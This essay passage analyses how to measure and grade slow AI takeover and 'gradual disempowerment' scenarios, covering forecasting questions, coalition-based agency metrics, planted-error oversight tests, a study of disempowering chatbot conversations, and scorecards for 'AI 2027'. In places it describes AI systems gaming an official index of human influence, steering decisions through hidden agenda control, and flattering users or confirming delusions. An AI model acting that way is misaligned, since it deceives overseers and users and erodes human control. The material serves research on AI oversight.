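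The answer is very different if we count people. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports that 52.4% of children aged 10 to 15 had at least one restricted account before the law, and 42.1% did three months after it began. Australia has roughly two million children of that age, so the drop represents about 200,000 children, less than 1% of the country's population. Even if every account holder of that age had lost access, they would make up less than 4% of the population.

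A grader who wanted a yes could still get one by counting all of the roughly five million people under 16, again about 18% of the population, since the law aims to keep them all off the platforms. The answer would then depend on whether AI systems are "responsible" for the restriction, which the question doesn't define. Parliament decided whom to exclude, and the software only helps enforce that decision.

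It doesn't enforce it very well, either. Half of the children who still had accounts said a platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said a platform had estimated their age wrongly. When eSafety asked parents why their child no longer had an account, 43.6% said the platform had deactivated it, but 36.3% said the child had done so and 26.6% said a parent had.

On a strict reading, then, the Australian law should not make the question resolve yes. A yes would be a false positive because the law, right or wrong, is an elected government's attempt to control technology companies, which is nearly the opposite of people losing influence. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* reports that about two-thirds of parents support the law, an independent review is due, and opponents are challenging it in the country's highest court.

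A question writer could prevent most such cases by counting a restriction only if no law or official had chosen the people it affected. This would also exclude cases where a government used AI to persecute its opponents, but that is a different danger from the one in most slow-failure stories. Restoring the expert's condition about an insufficient response would help too, although someone would then have to judge whether the response was insufficient.

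### When a no would mislead

False negatives are harder to prevent. In a hypothetical 2030, everyone can vote, travel, go online, spend their savings and apply for any job. But AI systems draft the laws, run the companies and advise the voters, and no election or shareholder vote changes what happens next. Every trigger would resolve no, although this is very close to what Christiano described.

The word "legally" in the fifth trigger creates a particularly large gap between the question and the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues, which starts with employers no longer hiring people because AI does the work better. That would not legally bar anyone from a job, so unemployment could reach 50% without the question resolving yes.

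David Duvenaud, one of that paper's authors, offered a historical parallel in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once owned everything and had absolute power, but they became figureheads with very little room to manoeuvre. A figurehead can keep his property and travel freely, so a test based on exclusion would miss the change. *Human empowerment in an AI society* would count him as disempowered, because it defines disempowerment as any loss of causal influence by humans, or by values they endorse, over decisions, infrastructure and the future. But that broad definition has no threshold, so a grader would again face the problem that the five triggers were meant to solve.

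The likelihood ratio shows how much each kind of error matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question has a 15% chance of resolving yes if slow failure is under way. If it isn't, the chance is still 10%, because governments and banks use AI for ordinary controls. A yes then has a ratio of 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 in favour of slow failure, and a no has a ratio of 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94, so neither answer would change a reader's mind much.

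Suppose that stricter wording reduces these chances to 10% and 1%. A yes becomes strong evidence, with a ratio of 10. A no has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.99 = 0.91, still close to 1, because nine out of ten slow failures would never set off a trigger. Anyone who wants reassurance that a slow failure isn't happening will therefore need other evidence, such as a continuous measure of human influence.

### Extinction as the yardstick

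The team scored the question against human extinction, so its score of 3.55% doesn't measure how well it detects slow failure. Critch's production web ends in extinction, but most slow-failure stories, including Part I of Christiano's post, don't have to.

A forecaster could be certain that administrative disempowerment would lead to a permanent loss of human influence, but think it would leave the chance of extinction unchanged. Both divergences in the formula would then be zero, so the question would score 0%, even though this forecaster would consider it an excellent indicator of slow failure. Three of the eight superforecasters said that a yes wouldn't change their estimate of the chance of extinction. Their answers don't show whether they thought a yes would be a bad sign in some other way.

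The scores of two other questions also suggest that the choice of ultimate question matters. One asked whether companies would leave a substantial part of their purchasing to AI by 2030, which is close to the early steps of the production web. The superforecasters thought this had a 35% chance of happening, but it scored only 0.02%, the lowest of any interview question they rated. The other asked about declining institutions by 2050, such as a sharp rise in corruption or autocracy, and scored 0.26%. On average, neither event would have changed the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk much. Both could easily have scored higher if the ultimate question had been about human influence, although automated purchasing could also be a sign of ordinary automation.

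A yes could be good or bad news, because the event can be a sign of danger and also provoke a response that reduces it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked why the experts expected a warning shot to go with a higher risk of extinction, when it might push leaders to take the danger seriously. The experts evidently thought the response would not be enough to offset the danger the event signaled. So did the two traders on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, which in May 2026 gave extinction a 34% chance after administrative disempowerment and 8% without it.

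The balance could be different for slow failure, which requires people to keep missing or mishandling the problem. If AI systems kept 5% of a democracy's citizens from voting, the public would have the clear warning that Christiano feared might never come. A backlash could then make his story less likely, even if the event also showed that the systems were dangerous.

The same method could work with a different ultimate question, and the interviewers sometimes asked how a different one would change people's answers. Using a loss of human influence as the ultimate question would first require resolution criteria, which are much harder to write than a threshold of 5,000 survivors.

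## Measuring human influence directly: indicators proposed in 2025 and 2026

The administrative disempowerment question would miss a slow failure that left people with their savings, votes and passports. Since 2025, several researchers have tried to measure how human influence itself changes from year to year. Much of this work responds to the gradual disempowerment thesis, which Kulveit and colleagues first published in January 2025.

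### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, read and believe. These systems also can't run without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture lasts only if people pass it on. A ruler who neglects the population badly enough ends up with strikes, unpaid taxes or too few soldiers.

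AI could remove the second reason. If a government gets most of its revenue from automated companies and runs its police and army with machines, it loses little by ignoring its citizens, even though they may still vote. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as each company and agency chooses whatever works best. The changes reinforce one another. Companies that depend on AI can use their wealth to shape laws and media, and a changed culture alters what voters ask for. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

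The thesis assumes continued progress in AI, as Jedlička finds gradual scenarios generally do. If progress stalled, the thesis would be untested, not refuted, so a fair grader would use conditional scoring. The thesis is also broader than Critch's production web. Raymond D (2025), who co-wrote the paper, objects in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a list of follow-up research projects, that some readers took it to be mainly about competition. Technology can also make people self-destructive when nobody gains a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do. A treaty that ended the commercial race would therefore test only part of the thesis.

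Kulveit and colleagues give baselines, which Christiano does not. Human labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Labour's share should fall if machines replace workers. If automated companies increasingly buy from one another, consumer spending's share should fall too, and companies will have less reason to respond to what households want.

They warn that prosperity could hide the change. In an invented example, people's share of all income falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows twentyfold. Their income doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2 (0.06 × 20) times the economy's original size, but spending from the other 94% of income now determines most of what the economy produces. Raymond D lists, among the main counterarguments to the thesis, that the economy will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. As the example shows, that could be true, and living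 standards could rise, even as people are left with very little influence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose further measures in their section on responses. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much those systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. For government, they suggest tracking AI's role in making policy and the complexity of laws, a rough guide to whether people can still understand them.

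Labour's share has a long official record, but a decline that matches a slow-failure story may prove little. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, defines the share as the compensation paid to workers in a sector divided by the sector's output. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Most of the seven-point gap between that figure and the 60% baseline probably comes from comparing two different measures, since Fortune (2026) reported that the same series already stood at 53.8% a year earlier.

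The share was also falling long before companies had much AI to use. It was 63.9% in early 2000 (Popular Information, 2026) and fell by an average of about 0.4 points a year up to the third quarter of 2025. It has since fallen twice as fast, which a defender of the thesis might cite. But Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and one year of faster decline is not enough to show that a new cause has taken over.

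Statisticians also revise the published figures. Daily Sabah gave labour's share for the second quarter of 2026 as 52.9%, but statisticians must have raised that figure since, because the third quarter's 53.0% was a record low. They made a larger revision to productivity growth for the second quarter, from 1.4% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) in August to 2.1% by November. A forecast that labour's share would fall below 53% in the second quarter would have been true in August and false by November, unless its author had specified which release to use.

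Consumer spending is a poor guide for a different reason. Its share of US GDP rose from 74% in 1929 to 81.8% in 1932, during the Depression, and fell below 54% in 1942, during the Second World War (FRED, *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2025). People presumably didn't gain influence over the economy by becoming poorer, so a fall in this share wouldn't necessarily mean they had lost it.

### Counting who can decide

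Instead of using national statistics, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, ask which groups can settle a decision. Their model, which they built at RAND, draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. They propose three metrics:

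- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can decide and how many there are;
- minimal coalition size, or how few members are enough;
- the composition of minimal coalitions, or how many of those members are people and how many are AI systems.

In a committee of five people that decides by majority vote, any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive groups. Ten of them are minimal, because there are ten ways to choose three people out of five. The minimal size is three, and every member is human.

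AI could change these numbers in several ways. In what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, people lose their places. If software takes over the work of two members and nobody fills their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain votes. The table shows how the ten minimal coalitions change as AI systems replace the members one at a time.

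| AI seats out of five | Only people | Mixed | Only AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat reduces the all-human coalitions from ten to four, although people still have four of the five votes. With two AI seats, people can decide without an AI only if all three agree. The average number of people in a minimal coalition falls by 0.6 with each AI seat, so a grader who reported only the average would miss how early people lose most of their options for deciding without an AI.

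The model's terminal state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. Three AI seats out of five could be enough to reach it. If the three systems vote independently, there are still ten minimal coalitions. If they are copies of one model and always vote together, they are in effect the only minimal coalition, because their three votes always decide the outcome. A grader would therefore have to count the AI seats and check how closely the systems' votes match.

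This definition doesn't require AI to be in charge. A human dictator fits it, and so does a committee of five people who must all agree, since the whole committee is then the only minimal coalition. Distinguishing these cases from AI control requires checking who is in the coalition. The count also can't show whether the change is permanent, because an organisation might give the seats back to people. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why that may not happen: the AI systems would have to agree to it, people might have lost the necessary skills, and it would be costly to remove systems embedded in many decisions. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making.

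The remaining pathway is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who vote. Suppose all five committee members are human again and have to choose between plans A, B and C. Two members rank the plans A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. In head-to-head votes, A beats B by three to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. An AI system that draws up a shortlist of two plans can therefore make any of the three plans win. For example, if it leaves out A, the committee chooses B by four votes to one.

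A count based on votes would still give ten minimal coalitions of three people each. A better count would cover the whole decision, including the shortlist. To guarantee a particular plan, three members now also need the AI system to list it, so every minimal coalition consists of three people and the system. But a grader has to know who draws up the shortlist to make that count, and Boudreaux told RAND that agenda control would be practically invisible to the people it affects.

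*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns of the same gap, in which people keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It sketches a scale of effective human agency from 0 to 1, but notes that deciding which forms of influence count requires value judgements. A single number would also not show how influence is distributed among people.

Boudreaux suggested trends that organisations could record more easily: how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how broad the AI systems' authority is. In June 2026 he and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" to apply the model to new AI systems.

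### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

Researchers have already measured disempowerment in individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. The paper defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they believe false things about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their own values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is no less empowered on this definition.

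Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical tasks, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. A conversation has severe potential for reality distortion, for example, if the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents fabricated information.

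Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over their moral judgements or personal decisions were rarer, but each kind appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

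Signs that people had adopted a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values appeared in 0.018%. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common and rose sharply around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those topics. But more vulnerable people may have started to leave feedback, or users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Signs of actual disempowerment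 rose in the summer of 2025 and then fell.

The rates are also uncertain because Claude models were rating conversations with Claude. More than 95% of their ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but this is a lenient test, since a model that rated every moderate case as severe would pass it. The study covers one company's product, treats each conversation separately, and doesn't compare the results with the bad advice people get from friends, astrologers or web forums.

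Even a reliable upward trend wouldn't show that people were losing influence over institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two might be connected because teams of people and AI systems will probably outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams are situationally disempowered, more and more important work could stop reflecting human values. Testing this would require data on what such teams produce, which chat transcripts mostly don't contain.

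The study's most useful result for grading slow-failure stories is that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is close to the mechanism in Part I of Christiano's post, in which a measured proxy improves while the thing people care about gets worse. The study found less support for the next step, in which optimizing for approval makes the problem worse. Developers often train chatbots with preference models, which predict which answers people will like. When Sharma and colleagues used one to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, disempowering answers became neither much more nor much less common.

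### Bundles of questions

A forecaster can also combine many small questions into an index. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the forecasting site Metaculus does this for American democracy. The group Bright Line Watch chose 153 questions about possible threats to democracy. One is whether, in any state election during 2026, a party will stop a rival from appearing on the ballot, and forecasters gave that a 3.5% chance. The index rises when forecasters raise such probabilities. Its expected level for 2027–2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later settled at 39%.

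Although this index was not designed for AI, a similar bundle of questions could suit slow failure because its value can change before any of the events it covers happen. For example, the probability that forecasters give to auditors losing track of an industry's spending might rise from 5% to 15% years before a yes-or-no question about it resolves. A bundle also depends less on the wording of any one trigger than the administrative disempowerment question does.

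The choice of questions can strongly affect an index's result. Astral Codex Ten points out that the question on bribery mentions cryptocurrency, a channel so far associated with Republicans, and that outsiders can't tell whether the index's writers searched as hard for Democratic forms of corruption. It also casts doubt on the figures for 2021 to 2024, because the writers chose the questions in 2025 and may have preferred new threats to ones that had already come true. Someone who wrote a slow-failure index in 2026 and calculated it back to 2019 would have the same problem, and would almost certainly find that human influence had declined.

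The questions in a bundle are also correlated, like the shrinking occupations in the production web example, so one impressive AI model could raise many of the probabilities at once. And if experts fail to recognise a slow failure while it is happening, as Christiano feared, they may forecast little danger throughout it.

*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a composite index of power over AI. It would compare groups such as technology companies and civil society, so it could show a few people gaining power at the expense of the rest, but it isn't meant to show everyone losing power to machines. The paper lists common mistakes in measuring power, including treating it as a single number and reducing it to resources such as money. Raymond D likewise wants several indicators, with some allowance for what is important but hard to measure. A grader could partly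 meet both concerns by publishing the result for each question alongside the total.

### Why adoption figures aren't enough

Many existing figures measure adoption. Eurostat data in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) show that the share of EU enterprises using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025. The main objection to relying on such figures, given in the blog post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that they don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, programmers may have lost control of their work, or they may just be getting more done.

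The post suggests adding other evidence, such as interviews, people's own reports of feeling disempowered, and tests of whether they can predict what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more power than one who picks from whatever an image generator offers. Self-reports would miss some of the worst cases, though, because most of the people Sharma and colleagues found acting on distorted beliefs still held those beliefs.

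Boudreaux's override rate looks more direct than adoption, but it can mislead in the same way. If reviewers never overturn a correct recommendation,

override rate = e × d

where e is the share of AI recommendations that are wrong and d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose e is 10% and d is 80%, so reviewers override 8% of recommendations. If the AI system improves until only 1% of its recommendations are wrong, the override rate drops to 0.8%, and that is good news. If the system stays the same but the reviewers become careless and catch only 8% of its errors, the rate also drops to 0.8%.

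*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes telling these cases apart by sending reviewers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. This measures d directly. If reviewers catch 160 of 200 planted errors, d is about 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points.

A commenter under the post liked the idea but pointed out that oversight can fail in other ways. Reviewers may spot an error and do nothing because they worry about liability, or an organisation may respond too slowly. Testers will also tend to plant the kinds of error they already expect. A better test would record how long people took to correct each planted error. Testers could also look for agenda control by removing a strong option from an AI system's shortlist and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

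A low catch rate would still be only weak evidence of slow failure, because people become careless around any machine that rarely goes wrong. Under ordinary automation, a company that learns its reviewers miss most errors has good reason to fix the problem, since errors cost money. In the production web, the company would lose to rivals that skip the checks, so it leaves the problem alone. The catch rate a year after managers learn of the problem should therefore distinguish the accounts better than the first result does.

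### Ten indicators

The table lists ten indicators that follow from the stories by Christiano and Critch, the gradual disempowerment thesis and the research it prompted. The thresholds are illustrative and apply to the end of 2031. An indicator discriminates between slow failure and ordinary automation if the two would produce clearly different readings, giving a likelihood ratio far from 1.

| Indicator | Data source | Latest reading and date | Threshold | Under slow failure | Under ordinary automation | Discriminates? |
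|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share: workers' pay as a share of US nonfarm business output | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.0%, third quarter of 2026 | Below 45% | Falls | Falls, perhaps more slowly | No |
| AI adoption: share of EU enterprises using AI | Eurostat | 20.0%, 2025 | Above 75% | Rises | Rises | No |
| AI layoffs: US job cuts that employers attribute to AI | Challenger, Gray & Christmas monthly count of announced job cuts | 20,992, November 2026 | 1 million in a year | Rises | Rises | No |
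| Consumer spending as a share of US GDP | US national accounts | About 70%, baseline from 2025 | Below 60% | Falls | Steady, but falls in an investment boom | Weakly |
| Severe reality distortion potential: share of chatbot conversations | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076%, December 2025 | Above 0.76% | Rises | Steady, or falls as developers fix it | Weakly |
| Crime gap: difference between the trends in police figures and in surveys of victims | Police records and household surveys | No agreed baseline | Police figures down by a fifth while surveys show a rise | Widens | No steady trend | Weakly |
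| All-human coalitions: share of minimal coalitions with no AI member, for high-stakes decisions | Agency audits | None yet | Zero in a third of large organisations | Falls towards zero | Stays high | Yes |
| Traceable spending: share of automated companies' large transactions that outside auditors can trace | Random audits under an enforced law | None yet | Below half after three years | Falls | Stays high | Yes |
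| Planted errors: share that reviewers catch a year after managers learn of a problem | Independent tests | None yet | Below half in most organisations tested | Stays low or falls | Recovers | Yes |
| Missing options: share of trials in which someone asks for a strong option that testers removed | Independent tests | None yet | Below a quarter | Falls | Steady | Yes |

Only four of the indicators discriminate well, and none of the four has a current reading. Figures on jobs, spending and technology were available first because statistical agencies already collect them for other purposes. Finding out whether people are in control usually requires testing them, which costs money and could embarrass the organisation that agrees to it.

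Making a threshold harder to reach doesn't fix a weak indicator. If labour's share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would be about 51% at the end of 2031, so a fall below 45% would be a dramatic change. That would be strong evidence that AI was replacing workers, but much weaker evidence that people had lost control, because they could still own and direct the machines.

The all-human coalitions indicator probably needs the most care. If it covered routine decisions as well as high-stakes ones, it would also fall because of ordinary automation, such as a warehouse system reordering supplies without human approval. The grader would need to list the high-stakes decisions beforehand and count any AI system that controls the shortlist as a member of the coalition.

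### When an indicator becomes a target

An organisation that has to meet a published target has a reason to improve the measurement without improving what it measures, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. An agency could meet such a minimum by giving three people a vote and ten seconds to approve each AI recommendation. Every minimal coalition might then include a person, even though people weren't really deciding anything.

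Planted errors would be only slightly harder to game. A company could learn what the errors tend to look like and train its reviewers to recognise them. It could also have an AI system flag suspicious cases before the reviewers see them. The catch rate would rise, but the reviewers might be no better at noticing real mistakes.

Slow-failure stories predict this kind of gaming, as with the police forces in Christiano's post. If he is right, AI systems would eventually become very good at raising an official index of human influence, as with other measures. A good reading would then be most misleading when people most needed an accurate one. A bad reading would be more reliable, because few organisations would have a reason to fake it.

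Raymond D lists this among the open problems in measuring gradual disempowerment, and notes that governments might themselves gain from reducing human influence in the long term. He thinks red tape is crucial in the short term but basically doomed in the long term. Early measurements are therefore especially valuable, because graders could collect them before anyone has much to gain by distorting them.

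Graders could also make gaming harder by publishing the kind of test they will run but keeping the planted errors secret and changing them every year. They could track a second indicator with no target attached, such as the number of old, unplanted mistakes found in random audits. If reviewers caught more and more planted errors while the audits kept finding old mistakes, someone would probably be gaming the test. Secrecy would also let a grader change the hidden criteria after seeing the results, so the grader could deposit a sealed copy of the criteria with an outside body before testing begins.

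## "What 2026 Looks Like" and "AI 2027": what dates make possible

Two AI stories have given graders much more to work with than the slow-failure stories, because their authors put dates in them.

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it year by year from 2022 to 2026, assuming each year's description was right when he wrote the next.

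In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a takeover story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems do more and more of its research, and during 2027 they overtake people at every task. In one of the story's two endings, AI destroys humanity. In the other, a small committee of company leaders and officials controls a superintelligence that obeys them. The authors wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so it is fair to grade the scenario as a forecast. However, they considered 2027 only the most likely single year for human-level AI, and their median dates were somewhat later.

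### Who graded what

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) covers the claims about 2022 to 2024. Spicer collected every statement that could reasonably count as a prediction, even "The hype is building", for a total of 35. He gave each one 2 points if right, 1 if ambiguous or nearly right, and 0 if wrong, plus a difficulty rating from 1 to 5. This took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (The post's total row lists 8 and 6 for the last two, which leaves the total short of 35.) The share of correct claims fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024.

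Such a score depends partly on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Spicer also had an AI model extract the claims, and the model combined the size of the largest models, their cost and their training time into one prediction. If only the cost turns out to be wrong, the combined prediction counts as one partial hit, whereas three separate predictions would count as two hits and a miss.

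In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario. It converted 15 numerical claims into a pace, where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Overall, the project estimated progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged that most of the non-numerical claims were on schedule.

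The authors got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 claims concerned computing power. A plain average of all the claims gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors also had to decide what they had predicted about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, because a graph they had shared contained an error. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as their model implied.

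A pace also gives a new date for each later event:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 (2025.25) and has AI taking over all coding around the start of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the date moves to 2025.25 + 1.75 / 0.65 = 2027.9, or late 2027. This is a useful way to update, but it treats every miss as a delay. The authors also ask whether events are veering off in a different direction, but they give no rule for deciding when that has happened.

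Outsiders have graded *AI 2027* too. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That is too generous on at least one claim, since the best SWE-bench score was 81% at the end of the year, still below the forecast.

The most systematic outside effort to score AI 2027 is a tracker of 53 predictions, run by someone in Hamburg with no connection to AI 2027's authors. AI agents collect the evidence, and the tracker's owner approves each change of status. In April 2026, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. So 17% were not yet testable, and 42% had no clear verdict, counting the emerging ones. The share that were confirmed, ahead or on track could honestly be reported as 51%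 (27 of all 53 predictions) or 87% (27 of the 31 with a clear verdict).

The tracker's owner also wrote that most of the capability predictions were running behind, although the tracker lists only four predictions of any kind as behind. This may be because a prediction that comes true late can still count as confirmed. Warnings about security did better. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before a comparable system appears in the scenario.

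In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may be because it had dropped the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been far behind.

### Three claims, from sentence to grade

Kokotajlo predicted for 2023 that "Revenue is high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so." In an interview with Kokotajlo, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, while training a leading model cost something over $100 million. The prediction doesn't name a company or include the cost of running the models. But revenue was so far above training costs that it holds on both a strict and a charitable reading, and Spicer counted it among the most impressive predictions.

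The claim about a capability is harder to grade. Kokotajlo wrote that in 2025 AI systems would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. An AI called Cicero played it well in 2022, although Kokotajlo recalls that it matched people only when they didn't know they were facing a machine. The claim was probably right if it meant what AI could do in 2025, but about three years late if it meant when AI would first do it.

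In the story, though, training on games is also how companies turn chatbots into agents that can use a computer for long periods. Such agents did arrive in 2025, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research. Kokotajlo told Collier that this part of the story was "totally wrong". A grader who counted only milestones would give him credit for the game and the agents, and would miss that he was wrong about how the agents would be trained.

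The social claim is that by 2026 the internet is "divided into territories", each with its own censorship and AI-driven propaganda, and that most people mostly stay in one. In the story, Mormons build a Christian internet with its own email and payment systems. Commenting under Spicer's post, Kokotajlo wrote that the part about the Mormons "totally didn't happen", but joked that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's Truth Social might mean things were basically on track. A year later he told Collier that he had basically missed on propaganda, then that the effect might be exactly as big as he had predicted without anyone realising it, and finally that he was probably just wrong. A reader of the interview thought he had been right all along, because flattering chatbots and recommendation systems influence people in less visible ways.

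These verdicts differ mainly because nobody has published the data, neither the people who run bot farms nor the platforms. The claim is also partly about causes. Collier pointed out that Kokotajlo had expected AI to drive the division, so people who switched networks because they disliked the old one's owner wouldn't count. And in the 2021 story, people inside a territory don't notice that their opinions are conforming to it, so asking them wouldn't show whether this had happened. Christiano's claim about legislation has the same difficulty, and a date doesn't remove it. A researcher could still use browsing records to test one part of Kokotajlo's claim, that most people mostly stay in one territory.

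### Why social claims are harder even with a date

Spicer had the impression that the specific technical claims were generally more accurate than the claims about society. The technical claims are also easier to grade, because companies and researchers already publish benchmark scores and revenue figures.

Social claims can be precise, however. The late 2026 section of *AI 2027* includes a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington and a 30% rise in the stock market that year. A grader would only need to choose a crowd estimate and a market index. The same section also describes AI taking some jobs and creating others, which would be true on almost any account of AI.

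Adding a number doesn't always make a forecast easier to score. "AI 2027" used a survey to measure how prominent AI was in the public's mind, and that prediction became its biggest error. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wondered whether it should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey showed no progress. That is plausible, but the prediction should still count as a miss.

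Political claims can also depend on decisions that governments keep secret. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026 and sends most of its new chips to a single site. The authors graded this as more of a miss, partly because they would probably have heard about it by now if it had happened. Measuring the pace of events against the scenario is not much use here either, since a government may never make the decision at all.

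### Grading milestones and grading an ending

In one ending of "AI 2027", AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, a Croatian report on coverage in The Guardian. Nobody can grade that prediction yet. The high scores so far are for the early part of the scenario, which the authors based heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmarks. They warned that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026, when AI starts to speed up its own development.

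*AI 2027* has two endings that share every event up to late 2027, so even a perfect score for 2025 and 2026 would be no evidence for one ending over the other.

A good score can still raise the probability of the bad ending indirectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and losing control a 30% chance if rapid progress happens. The probability of both is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If good scores on the story's setting raise the first figure to 60%, the probability of both rises to 18%. The 30% stays the same because it has to rest on other evidence, such as experiments on whether AI systems keep the goals their developers intended.

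The scenario's account of those goals is one of its least certain parts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that the authors had put perhaps 10% or 20% on their specific guess about what the AI would want. Graders also can't simply look up what an AI wants. One commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that "aligned" is for now "a claim, not a measurement".

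Kokotajlo's earlier success is some reason to take the later scenario seriously. *AI 2027* cites his 2021 predictions of step-by-step reasoning, longer computation before answering, export controls on chips and $100 million training runs, all of which are claims about the setting. When Collier asked how much this record should raise people's trust in him, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thought *AI 2027* was easier in one respect, because it looked fewer years ahead, but it also needs more technological transitions to go as described.

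The ending also lacks agreed resolution criteria. In November 2026 Lifland worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the replies in *Quickly, There's No Time*. One person asked whether people might have lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee noted that some people use the phrase to mean extinction, and others use it to mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment.

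### Being wrong in public

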